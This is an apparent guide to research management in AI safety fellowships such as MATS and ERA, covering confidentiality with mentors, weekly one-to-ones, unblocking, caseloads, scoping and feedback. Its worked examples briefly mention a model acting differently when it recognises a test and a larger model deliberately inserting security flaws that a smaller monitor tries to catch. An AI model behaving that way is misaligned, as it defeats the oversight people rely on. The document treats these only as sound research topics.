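MATS acknowledged that fellows could be reluctant to tell their mentors about problems, because mentors also evaluate them. When MATS decided which fellows could continue after the winter 2023–24 program, it considered mentors' endorsements, grades for a written research plan and whether the fellow had obtained outside funding. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Mentors may also speak to grantmakers, and some hire their former fellows.

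Scholar Support at MATS separated support from evaluation. A fellow could tell a coach that the project was failing without the mentor finding out, and the fellow and coach could work out how to rescue it. But this confidentiality also kept useful information from the mentor, who might have been able to solve the problem in five minutes. By the end of summer 2023, Scholar Support staff thought the drawbacks of strict confidentiality were probably too great, and MATS planned to send mentors summaries with the fellow's consent.

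Later accounts suggest how managers have applied this. The person who wrote Perez's reports used to let fellows edit them before sending them. Holmes removed anything sensitive from meeting notes before sharing them with mentors, and thought a manager's core responsibility was to the fellows. Both managers were describing their own habits, and others may share more or less with mentors.

Suppose a fellow is a week behind because of insomnia. The manager could report that the dataset will be ready on Friday instead of Monday, so the mentor can change the schedule without learning about the fellow's health. Keeping the insomnia private becomes harder if the delay lasts a month. The mentor may ask whether the fellow is reliable enough to recommend for an extension, and what the fellow told the manager in private is relevant to the answer.

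Consent does not entirely solve the problem. Fellows may worry about what the manager will think if they remove a paragraph from the report, and refusing any report may make the mentor suspicious. Some mentors also value reports because fellows don't tell them everything. One told MATS that updates from someone else were a useful check for things the mentor ought to know but the fellow had not said directly.

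Research managers also have some part in the program's own judgments of fellows. In the winter program, managers helped fellows prepare their research plans, and MATS alumni graded them. But the London practitioner who prefers the title "research coach" wrote in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the job includes helping MATS track patterns and fellows' engagement. Fellows have to meet a minimum standard to continue after the main program. A senior manager who tells a director that a fellow is at risk may be trying to get the fellow more help, but the director could remember the warning when deciding about an extension.

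The risk is greater because good managers learn things that fellows do not volunteer. Avery Griffin, a former manager, wrote in the MATS recruitment post that the job requires finding out in 30 minutes how someone is doing, including what they are thinking but not saying. Fellows may answer such questions more freely than they would if they knew everyone who might hear about their answers.

MATS has a separate community health service for more personal matters. In winter 2023–24, a community manager helped with conflicts, including those with mentors, and offered emotional support and referrals to health services. MATS separated this work from evaluation "when appropriate" so that fellows could seek help without fearing consequences. Two-thirds of fellows met the community manager once, and a small number met with them often.

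Research managers may still be the first to hear about these problems. In its December 2025 posting, MATS expects senior managers to tell the Community Lead promptly about conflicts between researchers and concerns about community health. This can move a delicate matter away from the people assessing the fellow, but it also means more people know about it. MATS does not specify in the posting whether the manager should ask the fellow first.

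A manager can prevent some unpleasant surprises by explaining these limits at the first meeting. The fellow needs to know what goes into the mentor's report, whether they can change it, who else receives information, and whether anyone will ask the manager about an extension. Otherwise, the fellow and the manager could understand a promise of confidentiality very differently.

### Who should write the updates

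Fellows may also miss useful practice when managers write the reports. After MATS described its new model, one reader argued that fellows needed to learn to "manage up", which means keeping their supervisors informed and getting what they need from them. The reader suggested that managers write the reports at first and later help fellows write their own.

A MATS staff member agreed that managing up was important, and said it was one of the main subjects of the training for research managers. But the main program then lasted ten weeks, and fellows were already short of time to finish a project. The staff member argued that fellows could learn general communication skills elsewhere, while MATS gave them an unusual chance to develop as researchers. The staff member suggested that a workshop late in the program, or practice during the four-month extension, might teach the skill better. The manager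 who had worked with Perez added that helping fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors already took up a fair amount of time.

Lack of time is a good reason to spare fellows extra writing in the early weeks. It is a weaker reason toward the end, when a fellow may be about to join a team where they will have to explain their own progress from day one. Writing the update would also give the fellow more control over what the mentor learns, though the mentor would lose an independent account. As a compromise, fellows could report on their own projects after the first month, while the manager kept telling the mentor about problems that affected the whole group.

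## What happens in a research manager's week

A research manager has a regular private meeting, or one-to-one, with each fellow, usually once a week. Most of what the manager tells a mentor comes from these meetings. At MATS in London, Cameron Holmes's one-to-ones lasted about 30 minutes, and follow-up took about another hour per fellow. ERA's managers met each fellow for an hour and spent half an hour preparing. Managers spend the rest of the week on informal conversations and running the program.

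These figures are managers' own estimates, and ERA's come from a single summer. *About my Job* mostly describes fellows who had stayed on after MATS's main program, when managers can have more scope to contribute to the research.

### The one-to-one, step by step

The meeting usually starts with how the researcher is doing. ERA advised managers to begin on a light note, and Holmes asked about wellbeing as well as progress. Austin (2026), in *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, recommends asking about the researcher's emotions first, the project second and obstacles third. Asking about emotions first helps the manager interpret the other answers. If a dataset is late, a fellow who has been sleeping four hours a night needs different help from one who spent the week on a side project.

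Next, they compare last week's goals with what happened. This only works if the goals were specific. "Work on the dataset" will always seem partly done, but a fellow who planned to write 50 prompts by Thursday and wrote 20 knows that something went wrong. The manager can ask whether each prompt took longer than expected or whether other work got in the way. ERA found that setting goals every week protected some fellows from bad estimates, such as expecting to write a section in a day. Another fellow planned to use an implementation they expected to find in a software library, but the library didn't have one.

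The manager then asks what is stuck, which can take up most of the meeting if the answer isn't obvious. After that, the manager and fellow agree on goals for the coming week. ERA wanted them to choose concrete deliverables together. Holmes also used the one-to-one to plan experiments and look for weaknesses in fellows' proposals.

Finally, they prepare for the mentor meeting. Holmes talked through what the fellow was unsure about and what they needed from the mentor. Suppose a fellow has a 30-minute meeting and wants to know which of two comparisons to run. If they start by recounting the week, they may not reach that question until minute 25. The manager can suggest sending the results the day before and opening with the question. One mentor in Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* thought research management had improved these meetings a little. The mentor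 said that fellows sometimes brought a sensible plan for the rest of the program and knew the deadlines very well.

The content changes over the course of a program. ERA's sample agenda for week two had five items:

1. Any pressing questions or concerns.
2. The midpoint presentation, including how to structure it and why its content matters more than polished slides.
3. How the fellowship is going, and how the fellow's goals have shifted.
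4. Open time for whatever the fellow finds useful, such as research progress or trends in the field.
5. Remaining difficulties, next steps and concrete deliverables for the following week.

At ERA, the manager led the meeting and took notes, then asked whether the fellow wanted to add anything. ERA discouraged managers from raising new subjects during the meeting because it wanted fellows to come prepared. Some fellows would have preferred more unstructured time for quick feedback and reflection. Austin also wants the manager to bring an agenda, but thinks the meeting should leave time for everything the researcher wants to discuss.

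They also differ on scheduling. ERA recommended a fixed time, such as every Friday at 3:30, while Austin would let a researcher postpone the meeting to finish a better piece of work. Allowing this occasionally is considerate, but a researcher who postpones three weeks in a row may be avoiding a conversation about being stuck, which is easier to notice when the meeting has a fixed time.

Some fellows need much less. Holmes found that the relationship could be little more than a brief weekly progress check. An experienced researcher working alone at MATS told Rocket and colleagues that the manager had helped with ideas for the required research plan, but that their other meetings were not a great use of time.

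The follow-up work includes commenting on drafts, tidying meeting notes for the mentor, reviewing job and grant applications, and sorting out practical problems. Holmes called this work "lumpy". A manager might do almost nothing for a fellow one week and spend an afternoon on their paper the next.

### Finding out what is stuck

Unblocking means finding out what is stopping a researcher from making progress and getting it removed. This is urgent in short programs. Pivotal's 2026 fellowship lasted nine weeks, so an obstacle that went unnoticed from one weekly meeting to the next would have lasted a ninth of the program.

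In its October 2026 job posting, MATS asks for managers who can "elicit and solve blockers" quickly. Eliciting blockers is often harder than solving them, because fellows may not know what is slowing them down. One fellow told Rocket and colleagues that their manager kept asking questions to find the exact problem. During these conversations, the fellow realized that they were almost constantly short of sleep. The fellow probably wouldn't have discovered this if the manager had only helped with planning.

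Fellows' and managers' accounts suggest five broad kinds of obstacle: technical, informational, logistical, interpersonal and motivational. A manager who mistakes one kind for another will probably offer the wrong help.

**Technical obstacles** include code that fails and experiments that give implausible results. Some MATS managers can review code or help with the engineering. Others can ask the fellow to explain the problem and list what they have ruled out, then find someone who knows the method. If the problem is only a software error, another fellow or an engineer may be able to fix it. The mentor needs to know if a solution would change the method or what the results mean.

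**Informational obstacles** arise when a fellow needs information that somebody else has, such as a deadline, the location of a dataset or the mentor's opinion of a plan. The manager can often solve these with one message. When a manager doesn't know the answer, they still need to find out who does. One MATS mentor complained that a manager couldn't answer a fellow's questions about applying for an extension, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge of extensions.

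**Logistical obstacles** include problems with computing, money and equipment. One fellow credited their manager with helping to set up cloud computing, and Holmes helped fellows with computing administration and reimbursement rules. A manager can deal with a missing password or an unpaid claim, but a request for much more computing power usually has to go to whoever controls the budget. In MATS's recruitment post, its managers mentioned that the organization has grown large enough to advertise a separate job for handling its computing needs.

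**Interpersonal obstacles** can be simple misunderstandings, such as two collaborators each believing that the other is checking the data. *Six research pitfalls and how to avoid them*, a guide that includes advice for research managers, recommends naming one person directly responsible for each task and warns that critical accuracy checks may otherwise not happen. In a more serious quarrel, the manager can talk to each person separately and help them agree on how to work together, but should involve the program's community staff if someone reports mistreatment or if the manager is part of the dispute.

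A fellow faces a **motivational obstacle** when they know what to do but keep putting it off. The task may be boring, or they may fear a disappointing result. A manager can suggest a smaller first step, agree on a date and check that it happened. One MATS fellow said that a manager had encouraged them to do things they were putting off and then followed up to make sure they did. ERA's managers tried to reassure fellows who doubted their ability by pointing to the work they had already done and to the rigorous selection process. If a fellow is ill or exhausted, more reminders could make things worse, and the manager needs to help them find other support.

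A fellow who appears unmotivated may simply have too many tasks and not know which to do first. In summer 2023, when individual support at MATS was still optional, 28 fellows gave written feedback on what had helped. According to MATS, a quarter mentioned prioritizing tasks and 10% mentioned being held accountable. These fellows had chosen to seek help, so the figures may not apply to everyone.

### From a vague complaint to a removed obstacle

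Suppose a fellow in week five is testing whether a language model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The fellow tells the manager that the week was unproductive and they need more discipline. The manager asks what the fellow had planned to finish before deciding whether to suggest fixed working hours.

The plan was to run the model on 400 prompts. The fellow started the job on three evenings, and each time it had stopped by morning after about 290 prompts. They assumed their code was using too much memory and spent two days rewriting it. The manager asks whether the job always stopped after the same length of time. The fellow checks the records and finds that it ran for eight hours each time.

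The manager doesn't know what this means, so they ask the person who runs the shared computers, who explains that the system ends every job after eight hours. At the rate it was going, the fellow's job needed eleven. The fellow can split the prompts into two batches and run them on successive nights, without changing the experiment or waiting for the mentor.

The cause was a missing piece of information, although the problem had looked motivational at first and then technical. The manager also asks why the fellow didn't contact the computing staff on the first morning, and learns that the fellow was worried about asking a stupid question. The manager introduces the fellow to the person who replied, and they agree that the fellow will ask for help after spending two hours on any future computing problem. Two days later, the manager checks that both batches have finished, because if they haven't,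 the diagnosis was incomplete.

### How many fellows one manager can support

Holmes's estimate of 30 minutes for the meeting and 60 for follow-up comes to 1.5 hours per fellow per week. ERA's weekly estimates range from 1.5 to 4.5 hours:

| Task | Hours per fellow per week |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 |
| Preparation | 0.5 |
| Feedback on work | 0–0.5 |
| Discussing ideas and careers | 0–1 |
| Chance conversations about work | 0–1 |
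| Chatting on Slack | 0–0.5 |
| Total | 1.5–4.5 |

A manager with 6 fellows would therefore spend 9 hours a week on them by Holmes's estimate, or 9 to 27 by ERA's. With 14 fellows, that rises to 21 hours by Holmes's estimate, or 21 to 63 by ERA's. All 14 are unlikely to need the maximum at once, but even an average of three hours each would take 42 hours a week, slightly more than a full-time job.

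Counting only meetings can understate the workload. US-RSE's *How To Quickly Start One-on-Ones with your Research Computing Team*, a guide for people who manage research computing staff, estimates that 12 people require about 6 hours of meetings a week. At Holmes's rate, follow-up for 12 fellows would add 12 hours.

Outside these weeks, ERA's managers estimated that they also spent 2 to 5 hours per fellow on the project's theory of change, mostly before the program, and 1 to 2 hours after it commenting on the final work. For 14 fellows, that adds 42 to 98 hours.

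Advertised caseloads vary considerably. In their recruitment post, MATS's managers wrote of "something like 6 scholars" each. GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes a Washington job with around 10 fellows per cohort. In London, GovAI now expects a manager to support 10 to 15, while an earlier advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, put the number at around 15. Of two part-time jobs advertised in April 2026, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance* involved 5 to 8 projects and *Research Manager, AI Governance* involved 8 to 14 fellows.

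| Job | Fellows or projects | Weekly hours at 1.5 each | Weekly hours at 4.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Part-time, remote or Cambridge | 5–8 | 7.5–12 | 22.5–36 |
| GovAI, Washington | About 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Part-time, mostly London | 8–14 | 12–21 | 36–63 |
| GovAI, London | 10–15 | 15–22.5 | 45–67.5 |

The hours in this table are calculated from Holmes's and ERA's estimates, and the employers may expect different hours. GovAI's managers, for example, probably spend less time reading drafts, since supervisors lead on feedback. But 14 fellows would fill a half-time job even at the lowest rate.

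MATS's figure of six may also be too low for some managers. MATS gives a range of 20 to 64 fellows for a senior manager's team. If the senior manager takes none, that is five to seven fellows per manager at the low end and at least 16 at the high end.

As caseloads grow, managers will probably cut informal contact first. Chance conversations and Slack messages account for half the difference between ERA's lowest and highest estimates. But some ERA fellows thought talking with managers about their field, often informally, was the most valuable part of the relationship. A manager with 14 fellows could keep every weekly appointment and still have no time for those conversations.

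### Work for the program

Research managers usually have work besides supporting fellows. When Holmes wrote about the job, direct research management took up less than half of Holmes's week. Holmes had always done a lot of operational work in London and by then also supervised other managers.

Holmes's projects included finding new office space, setting up a catering system, drafting policies and contributing to grant applications. Holmes also planned talks and social events, and ran sprints (short periods of planned work on internal projects, with daily meetings). Holmes often found this work less directly rewarding than working with fellows, but thought some of it might have had more impact.

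Half of a 40-hour week is 20 hours, enough for 13 fellows at 1.5 hours each but only 6 at three hours each. A manager organizing the final presentations may also have a dozen fellows asking for comments on their slides in the same week. ERA warned that new managers often try to squeeze management in between their other commitments.

Some program work, such as selecting fellows, happens outside the fellowship period, and MATS lets managers work remotely between cohorts. A weekly average for the whole year is therefore a poor guide to how busy a manager will be in the middle of a program.

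### Too much contact and too little

Managers can also get in the way. A researcher in London told Austin about a technical manager who required everyone on the team to send a message each morning listing the outcomes they would achieve that day, send another in the evening, and prepare slides for their weekly one-to-ones. The team was unhappy with this. The story is second-hand, and the manager may have had reasons that Austin didn't hear. But if each message took ten minutes and the slides took an hour, every researcher would spend more than two and a half hours a week reporting on their work.

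Daily targets may also distort the research. Someone who has to promise an outcome by evening has a reason to choose tasks that take a day and avoid a difficult problem that could take a week. Austin argues that poor managers reward people for reporting that everything is going to plan, whether or not it is. In a healthy team, researchers report negative results promptly and openly.

Daily contact can still be useful. Holmes included daily meetings and written updates among the services a manager could offer, but stressed that fellows' needs differ. A fellow who has trouble starting work may want to send a short message every morning for two weeks. It makes sense to agree on an end date at the start so that the messages don't become a permanent requirement.

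Too little structure also causes problems. In ERA's survey, some fellows wished that managers had reminded them more often of their original, ambitious goals. Fellows also wanted ERA to be clearer about what it expected of them at different times. Others appreciated a hands-off manager, and fellows generally did not feel pressured by managers. The same amount of contact can evidently suit one person and not another.

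The fellows who wanted more structure may not have wanted more reporting, since a daily report takes up their time and a manager can remind them of a goal in one sentence. ERA's managers recommended asking each fellow at the start what kind of support would suit them, then adjusting it as the project and the mentor's availability changed. Some fellows said they wanted managers to ask about their projects during coffee breaks. Managers assumed that others would find this stressful, so by default they only did it when the subject came up naturally.

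### When a shared dashboard helps

Austin recommends that a manager responsible for more than a handful of researchers keep a dashboard, a shared table that shows the state of every project. Unlike private notes, it lets colleagues see who would benefit from help.

A manager with four fellows can probably remember who is waiting for what, but with 14 it is easier to overlook that one fellow hasn't met their mentor for two weeks, or that three are waiting for access to the same model. A dashboard can help the manager keep track, and can also help a colleague take over when the manager is ill.

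Roberts Lab's *Project Management*, a handbook from an academic biology group, includes a sample table that gives each task an owner, a date, an expected output and a status. One task is marked "waiting" rather than "not started", so the manager may be able to help by finding out what the owner needs. According to the handbook, the purpose of written tracking is "shared clarity", not surveillance.

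Roberts Lab expects the project owner to send a brief update before a meeting, covering what they finished, what they didn't finish and why, current obstacles, decisions needed and next steps. A fellow who does this weekly can spend more of the one-to-one discussing the obstacles. The manager can also copy the main points into the dashboard instead of asking the fellow to report them twice.

Other people will read the table, so the manager should be careful about what goes into it. Deadlines, missing equipment and the date of the last mentor meeting are usually safe to include, but a remark that someone seems exhausted is not. The manager should also remove columns that nobody uses, such as a progress score that fellows have updated every Friday for a month without anyone acting on it.

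## How managers help scope and prioritize research they do not direct

A fellow can meet every weekly goal and still spend a month on an experiment that cannot answer the research question. A research manager with no authority over the project can sometimes prevent this by asking the fellow to reconsider the plan. Neel Nanda wrote in *My Research Process* (2025), a guide for researchers, that people would be shocked at how effective it is to ask someone whether they are doing the best thing for the project's goals. Nanda was writing as a researcher and mentor, but a manager needs no technical knowledge to ask this. Holmes found that a manager could contribute a surprising amount by prompting the fellow to think about priorities, collaboration and what they were unsure of, while discussing the project only in the abstract.

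One MATS fellow told Rocket and colleagues that a manager had encouraged them to think about the theory of change behind their research. Another said their manager gave them "a space to question what I was working on". MATS selected these comments from its own survey, so they illustrate the help managers can give without measuring how common it is.

### Scoping a project before it starts

ERA offered its managers a mnemonic for scoping, the "Five W's and an H":

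- Who needs to take part?
- What would count as success?
- When does the work have to be finished?
- Where can the fellow get help?
- Why is the project worth doing?
- How will the fellow go about it?

Some of the answers are practical, such as the deadline and the name of someone who knows the dataset. Defining success is harder. A fellow who wants to "understand deception in language models" will not know in week eight whether they have finished, but they will if the goal is to find out whether two published lie-detection methods still work on a newer model.

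ERA's managers usually lacked specialist knowledge of the projects. They worked from each fellow's proposal, asked open-ended questions, and directed the fellow to people and reading that could fill the gaps. They also helped turn the answers into a plan with milestones.

A fellow needs a theory of change to explain why a project is worth doing. Suppose a fellow plans to compare how aviation and medicine report accidents. The fellow writes that regulators know too little about AI accidents, that a reporting rule would inform them, and that the comparison would help officials choose a good rule. In week four, the fellow learns that officials have already chosen the aviation model. The first two steps still hold, so the fellow can keep the topic and study what companies should have to report under that model. Without the written steps, the fellow might have abandoned the subject or continued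 with a comparison that officials no longer needed.

When a project pivoted, ERA found that a theory of change made it easier to see where to start again and which assumptions had been wrong. ERA estimated that this work takes 2 to 5 hours per fellow, with 1 to 3 hours of meetings before the fellowship and 1 to 2 hours of reading.

In winter 2023–24, MATS did not ask fellows for a research plan until halfway through the ten-week research phase. The plan had to describe the AI threat that motivated the work, a theory of change for addressing it, and a project that would put the theory into practice. Fellows knew more by then, and many reused parts of the plan in grant applications. But a fellow who discovered in week five that the project had no plausible route to reducing risk had only five weeks left to find another.

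### Deciding what to find out first

Most projects have several uncertain parts, and working quickly does not help a researcher who has picked the wrong one to work on. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), Jacob Steinhardt described often starting with the easiest part, only to reach the hard part and meet an obstacle that ruined the whole plan. Miranda (2026) teaches students to identify the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first, a technique that Michael Bernstein at Stanford calls "vectoring".

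Steinhardt also takes time into account, and recommends starting with the task that provides the most information per hour. Suppose a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. Task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If the researcher starts with A, there is a 10% chance that it fails and they save the 2 hours B would have taken, an average saving of 0.2 hours. If they start with B, there is a 35% chance that they save the 12 hours for A, an average of 4.2 hours, so B should come first.

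Starting with the riskiest task is not always best. In another of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for starting with the hard one. This assumes that researchers discover a failure only at the end of a task. If they could discover it at any point, starting with the hard task would be slightly better.

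Steinhardt made these numbers up and warned that researchers can't estimate real chances so precisely. A manager can still ask which part is most likely to make the project fail and how to find out with the least effort. Steinhardt recommends doing a quick check of every part, as far as possible, before completing any of them. For instance, before preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read several. Steinhardt went from making little progress for over a year to finishing a project every four months on average, but other changes contributed, and this is only one researcher's experience.

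The manager can also ask what the fellow would do next if an experiment succeeded or failed. If both answers are the same, the experiment may not be worth running. Nanda recommends a similar test for evidence, asking whether a result is more likely under one hypothesis than another. A result that is equally likely under both cannot help the fellow choose between them, even if it fits the one they favor.

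In a fixed-term program, adding one experiment usually means giving up another. Nanda advises researchers to be ruthless about dropping weaker directions, but warns that someone who keeps switching will learn nothing. He distinguishes a project's overall goal, which takes months, from sub-goals that take weeks and objectives that take days. A manager can ask which sub-goal each task serves and suggest dropping any that serve none. Nanda also advises against setting priorities while doing the work. The weekly one-to-one is a good time to reconsider the plan, so that the fellow can follow it for the next few days without constantly questioning it.

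### An invented example: three experiments and time for one

This example is fictional. A fellow is studying whether a small, cheap AI model can monitor a more capable one. The monitor reads code that the larger model has written and flags any security flaws that the larger model introduced on purpose. The fellow has four weeks left and needs the last one for writing. Each of these experiments would take three weeks:

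- **Obvious flaws:** Run the monitor on 1,000 programs with blatant flaws, such as a password written into the code. In a small trial, the monitor caught 19 out of 20.
- **Comparison:** Give 200 programs with subtle flaws to both the monitor and an ordinary code scanner, which searches for known patterns without using AI.
- **Training:** Train the monitor on examples of sabotage and see whether it catches more.

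The fellow prefers the first experiment because it will almost certainly work. The manager, who knows little about code monitoring, asks what the fellow would do after each possible result.

| Experiment | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | Move on to subtle flaws | Look for a bug, then move on to subtle flaws |
| Comparison | Study what the monitor catches and the scanner misses | Report that the monitor adds little, and stop developing it |
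| Training | Report the improvement | Unsure whether the examples, the training method or the model was at fault |

The fellow can now see that the obvious-flaws experiment would change almost nothing, because they already expect the monitor to pass and a free scanner might do just as well.

The manager then asks how likely each experiment is to give a bad result. The fellow guesses 5% for obvious flaws, 40% for the comparison and 60% for training. Since all three take the same time, ranking them by chance of failure would put training first, but a failure there would be hard to interpret. Steinhardt says that failed experiments often rule out one way of carrying out an idea without ruling out the idea itself. The comparison is less likely to fail, but the fellow would know what to do next after either result.

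The manager suggests trying both tools on ten programs the next day to check that the scanner can read the files, and asks the fellow to take the plan to their mentor. The mentor agrees with the choice but notices that people wrote all the subtle flaws in the test programs. An AI model might hide flaws differently, so the fellow has the larger model write half of them. The manager didn't need to know the field to help the fellow reject two weak experiments, but improving the third took the mentor's expertise.

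### Who decides when they disagree

Programs differ in how much choice they give fellows. GovAI's fellows choose their own projects after taking advice. At MATS in winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. Ethan Perez wrote in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that he often set the direction for junior collaborators, such as people doing their first research project.

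None of these arrangements gives the manager the final word on the research. If the mentor and fellow disagree about a question or method in a project from the mentor's own research agenda, it makes sense for the mentor to decide. If the fellow brought the idea, the fellow has a stronger claim to the decision, provided the mentor is still willing to supervise the project. Experience alone doesn't determine who should decide. Nanda thinks mentors usually have better general judgment, but that researchers know far more about their specific problem and can sometimes make better decisions than even a very senior colleague.

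When a mentor and fellow disagree, the manager can help by bringing them into the same meeting, asking each what evidence would change their mind, and getting them to agree on when to decide. This is better than carrying messages between them, because the manager may garble a technical argument. The manager can speak with more authority about deadlines, computing budgets and the program's other rules than about technical questions. If the mentor wants an experiment that would finish two weeks after the fellowship ends, the manager can insist that they shorten it or arrange an extension.

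When only the manager disagrees with a plan, they need to explain the objection clearly to both the mentor and the fellow, and ask what early result would show that the plan was failing. If the mentor and fellow still want to go ahead, the manager's job is to help them do it well. Repeating the objection every week would make the fellow less confident without giving them new information.

### A clear purpose and a flexible method

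Whoever assigns work can help the fellow adapt to problems by stating the work's purpose clearly and leaving the method flexible. The fellow is usually the first to discover problems that the plan didn't anticipate. Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to run 400 prompts through two models by Friday, and one model becomes unavailable on Wednesday. The fellow can only report the problem and wait. If the mentor had explained that they needed to know by Friday whether newer models refuse more requests, the fellow could have used another new model or a smaller sample.

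A fellow may be embarrassed to admit in week six that they don't know why they are running an experiment, but the manager can ask the mentor without looking foolish. Fellows can't always change the method, however. If three fellows plan to combine their results, they need the same prompts and scoring rules, and the manager should make sure all three know which parts they can't change on their own.

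### Too much support and too little criticism

Holmes warned that a manager who gives too much support and too little critical feedback early in a project can lead a fellow into unproductive work, such as uninformative experiments. Pushing back did not come naturally to Holmes and took conscious effort, but Holmes thought a manager who was too deferential would fail the fellow.

A mentor may have heard about a plan for only five minutes, but managers who are not experts have reason to defer because they can assume the mentor has already checked it. In the fictional example, a friendly manager could have helped the fellow schedule the obvious-flaws experiment, find computing time and meet every deadline. The fellow would reasonably have taken this help as a sign that the experiment was a good idea.

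Managers can also misjudge how much a fellow wants to attempt. One fellow told ERA that they and their manager had different levels of ambition for the project. ERA did not say who was more ambitious. The mismatch caused no major problems, but ERA thought clearer communication about goals and more room for feedback might have helped.

Scoping can easily create a mismatch between a project and the fellow's goals or available time. Managers worried about deadlines tend to make projects smaller, so a fellow who hoped to publish at a major conference might agree to write a short blog post and feel disappointed for the next two months. A more ambitious manager might instead persuade a fellow to add a second study they have no time for. Before planning anything, the manager and fellow could each write down what a good final result would look like and compare their answers.

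Another ERA fellow felt their manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because the two had different worldviews. A manager who doubts a project matters can still help with it, but needs to discuss those doubts openly, since the fellow may notice them anyway.

### When a manager starts directing the research

Employers and managers disagree about how much research direction the role includes. The London practitioner who prefers the title "research coach" leaves the research to mentors and fellows, but still recommends in *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* that applicants gain experience in a program where they would give non-expert feedback on research ideas. The practitioner considers this similar to a big part of the job. In MATS's recruitment post, the research manager Jeffrey Heninger wrote that managers are involved in many projects without being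 the main person pushing them forward.

In some job advertisements, the role also includes advising fellows on what to research. MATS, in its October 2026 posting, wants managers with expertise in theory to give fellows informed feedback on research direction. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Research Managers*, an advertisement for ERA's 2026 winter fellowship, asks managers to help fellows find projects and counts opinions about which research agendas to prioritize as an advantage. Those opinions are useful while a fellow is choosing a topic, but a manager who keeps recommending others after the fellow and mentor have chosen one is competing with the mentor.

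Managers can also take over a project gradually without intending to. A fellow may treat a casual suggestion as an instruction, especially if the manager writes reports to the mentor. A fellow who follows one suggestion each week may be working on a different project by the time the mentor returns from a month of travel.

A manager is more likely to end up supervising the research when the mentor is absent. One MATS fellow told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor knew the project only at a high level and probably wasn't involved enough. The fellow still got sufficient mentorship from their manager, another fellow and conversations with others. But when a manager has to replace a mentor for more than a week or two, the program needs to know so it can find a second mentor or, if the manager is qualified, formally ask them to supervise the research.

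In ordinary cases, the manager can ask the fellow to check with the mentor before changing the question, the method or the interpretation of a result, but the fellow can move a task by a couple of days without asking anyone. Managers need to take the same care when commenting on drafts. If a manager changes "the monitor may catch subtle flaws" to "the monitor catches subtle flaws" because it reads better, the paper makes a stronger claim, and the mentor and fellow have to decide whether the evidence supports it.

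## How research managers handle performance, careers and wellbeing

Research managers at companies and in fellowships both give feedback, deal with conflicts, talk about careers and notice when someone is exhausted, but they have different powers and incentives. A company manager tries to keep good researchers, while a fellowship manager has a few months to prepare fellows to leave.

The interpretability manager's job at Anthropic includes hiring researchers and evaluating their performance, whereas a fellowship manager has no raises or promotions to decide. ERA also noted that an employer wants to keep researchers satisfied for a long time, which usually means giving them exciting work and room to grow. A fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks leaves less time for that, and projects at ERA did not have to fit an in-house research agenda.

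The goals a manager can set depend on how much time they have with the researcher. If a researcher's reports are hard to follow, a company manager can make clear writing a goal for the year and return to it after each paper. A fellowship manager with nine weeks left needs a smaller goal, such as a one-page summary that a stranger to the project can understand. ERA's coaching method suits this kind of goal. The manager and researcher choose a result and a date, list what could help, make a plan, and review progress every week.

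An employer's interest in keeping people can also bias a manager's advice. Replacing a researcher may take months, so the manager has a reason to play down a job elsewhere that would suit the researcher better. Fellowship managers don't have that incentive, but their programs want to show that fellows go on to work in AI safety. A resident at Constellation, a workspace shared by many AI safety organizations, argued in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) that counts of career changes and placements can hide people who are badly managed, unhappy or gone within six months.

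### Hiring researchers

A hiring mistake is worse for an employer than for a fellowship, because the researcher may stay for years. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, hired seven researchers at once. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in AI safety research and explain how they would approach it and share the results. The graders did not know whose proposal they were reading.

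Draganov, who leads the team's research, thought this test and the references would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process did. The interviews mainly helped judge whether someone would fit the team. The test cost around $10,000, which is small compared with seven salaries. But the team was only four months old, so it was too early to tell whether applicants with the best proposals also finish the best projects. A manager hiring this way could ask referees about things a proposal doesn't show, such as whether the person reports problems early.

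### Giving critical feedback

Criticism is easier to use when it describes a piece of work instead of a person's ability. LamaLab, a research group, asks its members to name the situation, the work and the effect it had. For example, a manager could tell a fellow that the main result in Tuesday's draft was on page six, so two readers thought the experiment had failed, instead of saying that the fellow's writing is unclear. LamaLab also recommends giving criticism in private, while there is still time to fix the problem. Members can point out a problem without having a solution.

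Colleagues often see things that a manager cannot. *Templates I made to run feedback rounds* describes how one people manager collected feedback for two groups of researchers working with Ethan Perez, using what the manager had learned about Anthropic's peer reviews. Each round had four steps:

1. The manager announced the round and explained what the feedback was for, such as deciding who would continue on the project or helping people reflect before it ended.
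2. Team members had one or two weeks to fill in a form about each colleague.
3. The manager gathered the comments about each person and shared them with that person and the project lead.
4. About a week later, the two of them met to clarify the comments, choose what to work on, and discuss what would have to change for the team to want to keep working together.

The first step matters especially in a fellowship, where people may not know whether a comment meant to help will count against a fellow who wants an extension.

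The manager recommends running a round about a third of the way through a project, such as in week four of a 12-week program. They first tried a shorter version after two and a half weeks, in which each pair talked for 20 minutes about two strengths and two areas for growth. One person learned about a communication problem early enough to improve, while others struggled to think of anything useful. The manager then waited for the team to settle down, and ran the full round two and a half months into a four-month project. People had plenty to say, but the manager thought they could have said most of it a couple of weeks earlier.

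Perez's fellows told the manager that the feedback was helpful, and the manager noticed that people became more direct. This is one person's account of their own method, with no comparison group, but the method takes little effort to try.

### Judging research when results are uncertain

A result alone doesn't show how good the research was. Suppose two researchers each spend three months on a method for detecting when a language model is lying. The first reports that the method works, but never checked whether it was only detecting long answers. The second discovers in week two that their own method has this flaw, tells the team, and spends the remaining time showing that two published methods have it too. A manager who judges them only by whether their methods worked will give the less careful researcher the better review.

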